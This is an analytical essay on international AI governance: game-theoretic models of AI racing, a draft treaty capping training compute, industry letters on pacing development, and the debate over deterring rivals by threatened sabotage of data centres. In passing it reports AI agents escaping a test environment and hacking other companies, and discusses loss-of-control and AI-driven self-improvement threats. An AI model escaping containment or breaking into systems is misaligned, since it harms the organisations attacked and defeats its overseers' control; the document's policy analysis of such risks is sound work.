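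The two games can differ by a single number. The table below uses illustrative payoffs, where higher is better, and both sides face the same choices.

| One side's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, that is, when p is above two-thirds. A government that is 50% sure its rival will hold back should race, because racing is worth 2.5 and holding back is worth 2. At 90%, it should hold back, because that is worth 3.6 and racing is worth 2.9.

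In the prisoner's dilemma, if a government's rival holds back with probability p, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, and holding back is worth 4p. Racing is worth more for every possible value of p. Even a government certain that its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back.

In the trust dilemma, inspections can therefore change a government's best choice by raising its confidence that its rival has stopped from 50% to 90%. They cannot do so in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a government does better by racing even with perfect proof that its rival has stopped. In both games, each side prefers mutual restraint, worth 4, to mutual racing, worth 2, so showing that a race would be terrible for everyone does not settle which game the governments are in. That depends on whether racing alone is better or worse for a government than a kept agreement.

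Katzke and Futerman's own figures are more favourable to a treaty. They assign 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to restraint alone (their argument requires reading the second player's payoff first in their table). With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (11%) that its rival will too. They therefore say that verification could be far from perfect. But nobody has measured any of these payoffs, and different ones can raise the required confidence from 11% to 67%.

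A single-round game also leaves out what happens after one side detects cheating. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the honest side discovers the other's project halfway through and starts racing too. The cheater then gets 5 for half the time and 2 for the other half, an average of 3.5, while the honest side averages 1. Because 3.5 is less than the 4 from a kept agreement, early detection turns the game into a trust dilemma, and each side again needs two-thirds confidence that the other will comply. The ABM Treaty benefited from a similar effect, because a nationwide defence took years to build in the open. The effect disappears if a few months' head start in AI is enough to decide the contest.

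The table also assumes that both sides face the same payoffs. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that drops this assumption. The model has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the side behind sprints to overtake it. According to the article, the side behind stops sprinting in the last case when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut.

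### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal is the draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Its ban on training above 10^24 operations would prohibit new models on the scale of some already in public use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times that many operations.

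They set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver cannot see the edge but knows it is getting closer.

An international body would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Governments would move their large clusters into monitored facilities, and inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty would allow, or training new ones. The body would also track new chips from the factory, and Scher estimates that about three factories worldwide make the crucial component. Large data centres are hard to hide because a single H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, but Scher is less confident about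 finding small ones.

Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors could interview researchers, place auditors in companies and rely on whistleblowers. Scher estimates that the leading companies employ only one or two thousand technical staff, which might make this manageable. It would be much harder if AI systems did most of the research, and that has begun to happen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its own successors.

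The ABM Treaty needed only two parties, but an AI treaty would need nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore puts both countries in charge of an executive council and has them bring in the rest by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

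Scher lists extra inspections, economic sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes as responses to violators and countries that refuse to join, with the destruction of AI infrastructure as a last resort. The precedents are the sanctions on North Korea, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. These precedents offer limited reassurance, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

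Katzke and Futerman think that such measures would hardly be necessary in a trust dilemma, because a state that trusts the others has no reason to cheat, and fear of the resulting conflict would deter it anyway. Scher's penalties make more sense as insurance in case the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty that cut the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 would turn that game into a trust dilemma. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake. Destroying a data centre might still work, because it would stop a state from winning the race rather than punish it for winning, though this argument for a treaty is close to the argument for deterrence by sabotage.

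Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the controls could help authoritarian rule, and that financial markets would suffer. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Calls for a ban and calls for a slower pace

The draft treaty is one of several proposals, and most of the others are much less specific. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, repeated the demand in Persuasion. Under Miotti's plan, each member country would ban superintelligence at home, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone else who tried to build it.

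Miotti thinks that governments must act soon because better algorithms and chips could, within a few years, make superintelligence cheap enough to build unnoticed. Rendall and colleagues share this concern but are less hopeful. They say that in the long run people will probably be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware, regardless of any treaty. A moratorium would then delay superintelligence, and its value would depend on what people did with the extra time.

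Support for a ban crosses party lines. Miotti lists among those who have called for one Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have asked for binding limits, but none of these supporters can commit the American or Chinese government to a treaty.

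On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for something weaker than a binding treaty. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for help in building the tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist.

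In an open letter, employees at the world's biggest AI companies asked Washington to back work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes this request, but its headline goes further than the letter does. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company as saying that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it down. Ways to pace development would be useful to a treaty, but a government could support work on them without agreeing to any limit.

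Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies. The model may fit them better than it fits governments. A company loses customers if it slows down alone and gains them if it races while others slow down. Unlike a government, it doesn't have to fear that its rivals will respond by bombing its data centres.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, and says that pacing does not mean halting. According to The New Indian Express, the essay divides cooperation with China into four levels of increasing ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full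 pause.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in Amodei's view, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He supports coordinating with China on safety but would keep American export controls on chips. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised copying of models' abilities, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

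These measures would make it harder to persuade China to accept a treaty. In the earlier table, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, but an agreement that kept China permanently behind might be worth only 2.5 to China. Since racing alone is worth 3 even in the trust dilemma, China would then have no reason to hold back, however much it trusted the United States. Chinese reactions suggest that this problem is real. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University's AI governance centre, had questioned an earlier Anthropic appeal for a slowdown because it came days after the company had reportedly filed to sell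 shares to the public.

Supporters of a complete stop object that Amodei asks for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, singles out Anthropic's promise not to use a new leading model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström also uses the image of a car in fog near a cliff and says the driver has to stop, not slow down a little.

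### Where the ABM Treaty appears

The proposals draw on a wide range of precedents, and the ABM Treaty plays only a small part.

| Source | Precedents | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | The US-Soviet statement of 1990 on strategic stability | An account of the stability that superintelligence would threaten |
| Scher's talk | The START treaties on nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, the Montreal Protocol on ozone | The claim that states have accepted comparable bans and inspections |
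| Scher and colleagues | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the ABM Treaty | A numerical ceiling and the wording on monitoring |
| Persuasion | Nuclear non-proliferation | The claim that rivals can cooperate in tense times |
| Amodei | Bank supervisors and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) | Evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

The reference to SALT reported in The New Indian Express comes closest to the bargain of 1972, because those talks produced both the ABM Treaty and a cap on offensive missiles. But a speed limit on AI would resemble the missile cap more than the ABM Treaty, and The New Indian Express objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. These proposals all ask every state to give up a weapon that might destroy its owner. That is closer to the ban on biological weapons than to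 the strategic idea of 1972, which none of them copies.

Scher acknowledges that the historical cases differ from AI in important ways. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build AI, and the most useful AI systems are also the most dangerous. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals with annual sales of around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a market value of about $4 trillion in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, but the gap gives some idea of how much more money opponents of an AI treaty would have.

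### A government that expects to win

The main objection is that a government confident of winning safely has no reason to sign. Suppose that winning the race and keeping control of the result is worth 6, war or loss of control is worth 0, and a kept agreement is still worth 4. A government that gives itself a 50% chance of a safe win values racing alone at 3, less than the agreement, as in the trust dilemma. A government that gives itself a five-in-six chance values racing alone at 5, more than the agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The two options are equal at a two-thirds chance. Two governments with identical aims could therefore be in different games because one is more optimistic.

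Katzke and Futerman reply that such optimism is hard to justify, because a winner has to escape war, keep control of the system and preserve its own political order. If the chance of getting past each danger were 80% and the three were independent, the chance of getting past all of them would be only 51%. For a two-thirds chance overall, the chance of getting past each one would have to be about 87%. Scher argues that while nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else.

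Both replies depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI, which experts disagree about. Amodei believes that companies can build it safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. The replies also depend on what governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek only security, in which case winning is worth no more than a reliable agreement and the payoff from racing alone can never exceed 4. President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that the American government values winning more than a reliable agreement.

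A government that is racing to build superintelligence out of fear of a rival is easier to persuade to join a treaty than one that is confident it can keep control. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. A treaty with inspections that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision. Inspections would not change the 10% chance of losing control, which is the estimate a confident government relies on.

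Accidents might change it. After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might have to slow AI development, and Amodei cited them as one of two reasons for the September essay. Trump responded to that essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax".

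## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that expects to win an AI race safely has little reason to sign a treaty, but a rival might still deter it by threatening to sabotage its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a strategy based on this threat and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt once ran Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, each state expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that could let it dominate them, so it does not attempt one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), a common name for the mutual vulnerability of the Cold War.

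### Why rivals would not wait

Suppose one state is about to build superintelligence. It can dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everyone if it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that other states will act before the project succeeds, because their survival is at risk in both cases. Promises would not reassure them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that Russia would take no comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

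The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. At an ordinary pace, a six-month lead may matter little. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about fitting a decade of research into a year. A state that reached that speed six months before its rival would do five years' worth of research in the meantime.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states already have the means to intervene. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise put into the race.

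The threatened responses escalate from espionage, which states already practise, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. The milder responses slow a project and warn its owner, who can still back off before the next one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these early responses to make clear what a rival will tolerate if diplomacy has failed to establish it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think threats alone would keep the peace. They want rivals to discuss which projects would provoke an attack and to develop ways of telling those projects from data centres that only run consumer services. They say states should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. States should also keep the ability to spy on and disrupt each other's projects, and avoid fortifying their own. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

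MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt predict that it will become "the default regime" as governments realise what is at stake. They also describe it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese reader might find those aims hard to reconcile with mutual restraint.

### The nearest counterpart to the bargain of 1972

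MAIM borrows the ABM Treaty's central idea, that defenses can be dangerous, while other proposals borrow the treaty's wording or verification methods. If peace depends on each side's AI projects being open to attack, a state that protects its projects weakens the peace, even if it means no harm. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty on this point, and the table extends their comparison.

| | ABM Treaty | MAIM |
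|---|---|---|
| What stays exposed | Cities | Large AI projects |
| The threat that restrains each side | Retaliation after a nuclear strike | Sabotage before a project succeeds |
| What would weaken the threat | Interceptors and radars | Hardened, hidden or dispersed data centres |
| What the protected side could then try | A first strike | A bid for dominance |
| The other side's likely response | More missiles | Earlier or heavier sabotage |

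Protection against sabotage could determine whether racing is worthwhile, as the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma show. A kept agreement was worth 4 to each side and racing alone was worth 5. Suppose that sabotage would stop a racing state with probability s, and that a state whose project fails ends up with 2. Racing is then worth 5(1 − s) + 2s, or 5 − 3s, which is less than 4 whenever s is above one-third. If sabotage has a 90% chance of success, racing is worth 2.3 and a sensible government holds back. If the government hardens its data centres until that chance falls to 20%, racing is worth 4.4, which is more than keeping the agreement. Hardening is purely defensive, but like the 500 interceptors in the earlier example, it creates a reason to act aggressively.

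The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A state with a secure nuclear force can wait, because it can retaliate after an attack, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, since it may be unable to respond afterwards. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, therefore thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to launch one.

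Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and call MAIM a form of pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means the stability of the nuclear balance is no evidence that MAIM would be stable.

### What a limit on protection would say

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "formal understandings" against fortifying data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states avoid hardening that could look like a drastic escalation. Neither work includes treaty language. A reader's comment defending MAIM, published beneath an essay by two of MAIM's critics, goes a little further, suggesting that states might agree to concentrate their computing power in a few places, disclose where it is and what it is doing, and leave it unhardened. The comment adds that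 a state could enforce part of this alone by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre that a rival began to build.

A treaty modelled on the 1972 ABM Treaty would need separate rules on hardening, hiding and dispersal. A rule on hardening could forbid the parties from putting large AI data centres underground or surrounding them with missile defences. Satellites could probably detect the digging. A rule on hiding could require each party to declare the location and power supply of every data centre above a certain size, and reuse the ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment. A rule on dispersal could confine large training runs to the declared sites, much as the ABM Treaty banned mobile launchers. This rule would be the hardest to check, since a company could spread a training run across data centres that look like any others.

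Computer security is harder still to limit. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists forgoing "cybersecurity level 5", the highest level of protection, among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles. But satellites cannot measure a company's computer security, and a spy agency that failed to break in would not know whether its target had broken the agreement or its own attempt had been poor.

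Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting AI projects against terrorists but not against the most capable states. The ABM Treaty drew a similar line, since the hundred interceptors it allowed might stop an accidental launch but not a full attack. The line is harder to draw for data centres because many attackers are stronger than a terrorist group but weaker than a superpower. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centres. Air defences strong enough to stop such drones would also make an American or Chinese attack harder.

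A company that leaves itself open to the best Chinese spies may also be open to criminals and weaker states, and a stolen model can be copied without limit. This conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. The comment defending MAIM describes theft by a rival as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That may be true of China and the United States, but it doesn't address the risk that the thief sells the model to someone else.

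An understanding between the United States and China would also leave both exposed to states outside it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. An anonymous saboteur would have little reason to fear retaliation, unlike a country that fired missiles at an undefended city.

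American policy debate is moving towards more protection for data centres. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls them increasingly valuable targets for physical attack and urges Congress to update the rules on their security. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences that they had barely begun to build. But to accept a limit on protecting data centres, governments would have to reject security that their companies and voters already want.

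### Red lines and false alarms

Deterrence works best when each side knows what would provoke the other. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the clarity of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps. The United States could move towards superintelligence so gradually that China would not think any single step worth a war.

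Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line, at least when a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and a company could hand over the rest one task at a time, so the last step would look much like the one before it to outsiders.

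David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time needed at months to years, and that if those projections are wrong, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line. That reply makes MAIM depend on inspections that states have not yet agreed to.

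Even a clear line is useless if a rival cannot see who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways to misjudge a rival's progress. American spies might conclude that China is racing to superintelligence when it is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. They might also miss a breakthrough that came from better methods and needed few extra chips. DeepSeek-R1, which cost far less to develop than its American rivals, similarly surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

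False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that a rival runs 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They have a 90% chance of spotting the dangerous project, but on average they will also flag 1.9 of the 19 harmless ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but if it waited for more evidence, it might act too late to stop the dangerous one.

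Arnold fears that each side would know the other faced this choice, and that both would feel pressure to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they say the race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM. They propose more openness, which is a stronger reason to ban hiding data centres than to ban hardening them, because a well-protected site can still be watched if it is declared. Openness also carries a risk, because spying that reassures a government about a rival's progress can help it steal the rival's work.

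### Whether sabotage would deter or delay

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. It could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney gives the counterargument that computing power is, for now, highly concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Each point may hold at a different stage. Destroying a few sites could interrupt the training of a new model, but it would not remove a finished model that its owner had copied elsewhere.

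An earlier RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr found a weakness that would remain even if sabotage worked every time. A state whose project is sabotaged loses only what it would have lost by giving the project up, so it might as well try. In the earlier calculation, a state whose project failed was left with 2. If it loses only the project, it is left with 4, the same as if it had never raced. Racing is then worth 5(1 − s) + 4s, or 5 − s, which is more than 4 unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Even with a 90% chance of failure, racing is worth 4.1. To deter such a state, the threat must include a further loss, such as a wider conflict, which makes the threat more dangerous to carry out.

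Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it deters no one. A state that races regardless must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and its rivals learn how far it is willing to go. On this defence, MAIM is more a way to slow rivals than a stalemate like the nuclear one it is named after. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly think deterrence can slow a rival's progress but not halt it, and they recommend it only tentatively, alongside international cooperation. The delay would be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer.

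Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects superintelligence held only by the United States to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
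| All three | about 25% |

These are personal judgements, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back. But the judgements show why someone can find each step plausible and still expect the strategy to fail.

### The risk of war

A threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it is willing to face the response. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney therefore suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat to show that vague warnings can deter. But if such a threat does deter attacks on American infrastructure, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres, and MAIM depends on China's willingness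 to carry out such sabotage.

Governments regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They deny that threatening sabotage is aggressive, because in their view the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. A government under attack may not see itself as the aggressor, particularly if the attacker has mistaken an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance.

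Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined when such fears might lead to war. Their working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the factors that push states towards a preventive attack and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed humans. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

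That second finding is awkward for MAIM, which relies on the state that is behind to restrain the leader. If the leader is the likelier attacker, an agreement to leave data centres unprotected would help it keep its rival behind. In a sign of American interest in doing so, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends that American officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. China would have good reason to doubt that it would gain from promising not to harden its data centres.

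### Protecting AI projects instead

Several critics would reverse the rule and encourage protection. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States also hide, disperse and harden its own. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Both proposals draw a different lesson from the Cold War than MAIM does.

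The disagreement is about whether a data centre is more like a missile silo or a city. Mazarr sees a protected data centre as similar to a protected silo, because an attacker gains nothing by striking first, while Hendrycks and colleagues see it as similar to a shielded city, because its owner can pursue dominance in safety.

Which comparison fits better depends on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing before a discovery becomes military power. If he is right, a protected project gives its owner no sudden chance to dominate, and there is little reason to leave it open to sabotage. But if AI that improves itself could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could overcome, protecting the project would remove the last means of stopping it.

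Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher way to reject MAIM, in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. Unlike Mazarr's plan, this approach would leave an American victory possible, so China would have more reason to fear it.

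Either plan would be most dangerous while it was incomplete. Hardening a large AI industry would take years, and a rival that expected sabotage to become impossible would have a reason to act while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. Mazarr proposes a promise not to attack first to prevent that interpretation, but concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

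## The case against limits and for keeping the lead

Some American strategists conclude from the distrust between Washington and Beijing that the United States should sign no AI arms control agreement and should stay ahead. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and to deny China the means of doing the same.

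### A capability that nobody can count

The ABM Treaty could set a limit of 100 interceptors because an interceptor is an object with one use. Dodge and Hochberg think AI is nothing like that. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write fraudulent emails at noon and help to design proteins in the evening, and an inspector would see no difference. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. In their view, the real contest is over what an AI industry needs: computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. (A note to the article discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part, from ideas that came up in conversation with one of the authors.)

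The United States and its allies control the most important of these inputs. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this advantage will last five to ten years, and they would use the time to restrict China's access to chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing, software and expertise. Export controls do not require China's agreement and leave American companies free to keep developing AI, whereas a treaty would limit both sides.

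They add that a state that obeys a limit on a weapon learns less about it than a state that secretly builds it. This is a fair objection to a ban on AI research, which would stop the party that obeyed it from studying systems it might later have to defend against. Their other precedent is weaker. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and some of what governments shared ended up in weapons programmes. This shows a danger of sharing technology, but a cap on training would not require governments to share it.

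Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, but their own policy depends on knowing where the chips are. They admit that today's export controls have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted chips through the cloud. To close these gaps, officials would have to do much of the counting that a treaty needs, and unless they closed them, export controls would not preserve the American lead for long. A treaty would still be harder to enforce than export controls, because its inspectors would need China's cooperation to learn what the chips were doing.

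### Whether China would cheat

According to Dodge and Hochberg, China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. If the United States stopped with an eight-month lead, China would catch up in 16 months even if it secretly continued at only half its normal speed.

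Much of the evidence for this prediction is about other countries. Dodge and Hochberg point to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear agreements. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which advises American officials to hold talks but not sign an agreement, adds two cases. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other parties had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

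These cases support the rule that an agreement favours the less scrupulous party when cheating is hard to detect. The rule is plausible, but it would apply to any secretive government. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, so it is also a poor guide to a treaty that includes them.

The evidence about China is less direct. Dodge and Hochberg say that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and avoids the obligations. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against about thirty targets and broke into roughly four. Chris McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he says that China has a poor record of keeping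 its arms control commitments, but gives no example of a broken one. He also cites chip smuggling and the copying of American models. The espionage, smuggling and copying show that China spies and gets around American restrictions, but it never agreed to those restrictions.

China's behaviour in negotiations doesn't fit well with the prediction that it would sign a treaty and cheat, since a government with that plan should be eager to sign. At the first official talks on AI, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists believe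 arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline, which implies that they expect treaties to constrain the countries that sign them.

China may like vague declarations but dislike verified caps. If so, Dodge and Hochberg are right to worry about a loose agreement, but their argument is much weaker against a strict one, which China would be reluctant to sign.

### Speed as a source of stability

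Sarah Kreps makes a separate argument for moving fast that would hold even if China kept its word. Her argument is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes in the long period before AGI, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is or what it intends. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. A faster transition would leave less time for such crises. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

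Moving faster can lower the total risk of war by shortening the period of uncertainty, but only if it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. If each year of uncertainty brings a 2% chance of war, the total chance is 33% over twenty years and 18% over ten. But if hurrying doubles the yearly risk to 4%, the total over ten years is 34%, about the same as over twenty years at 2%.

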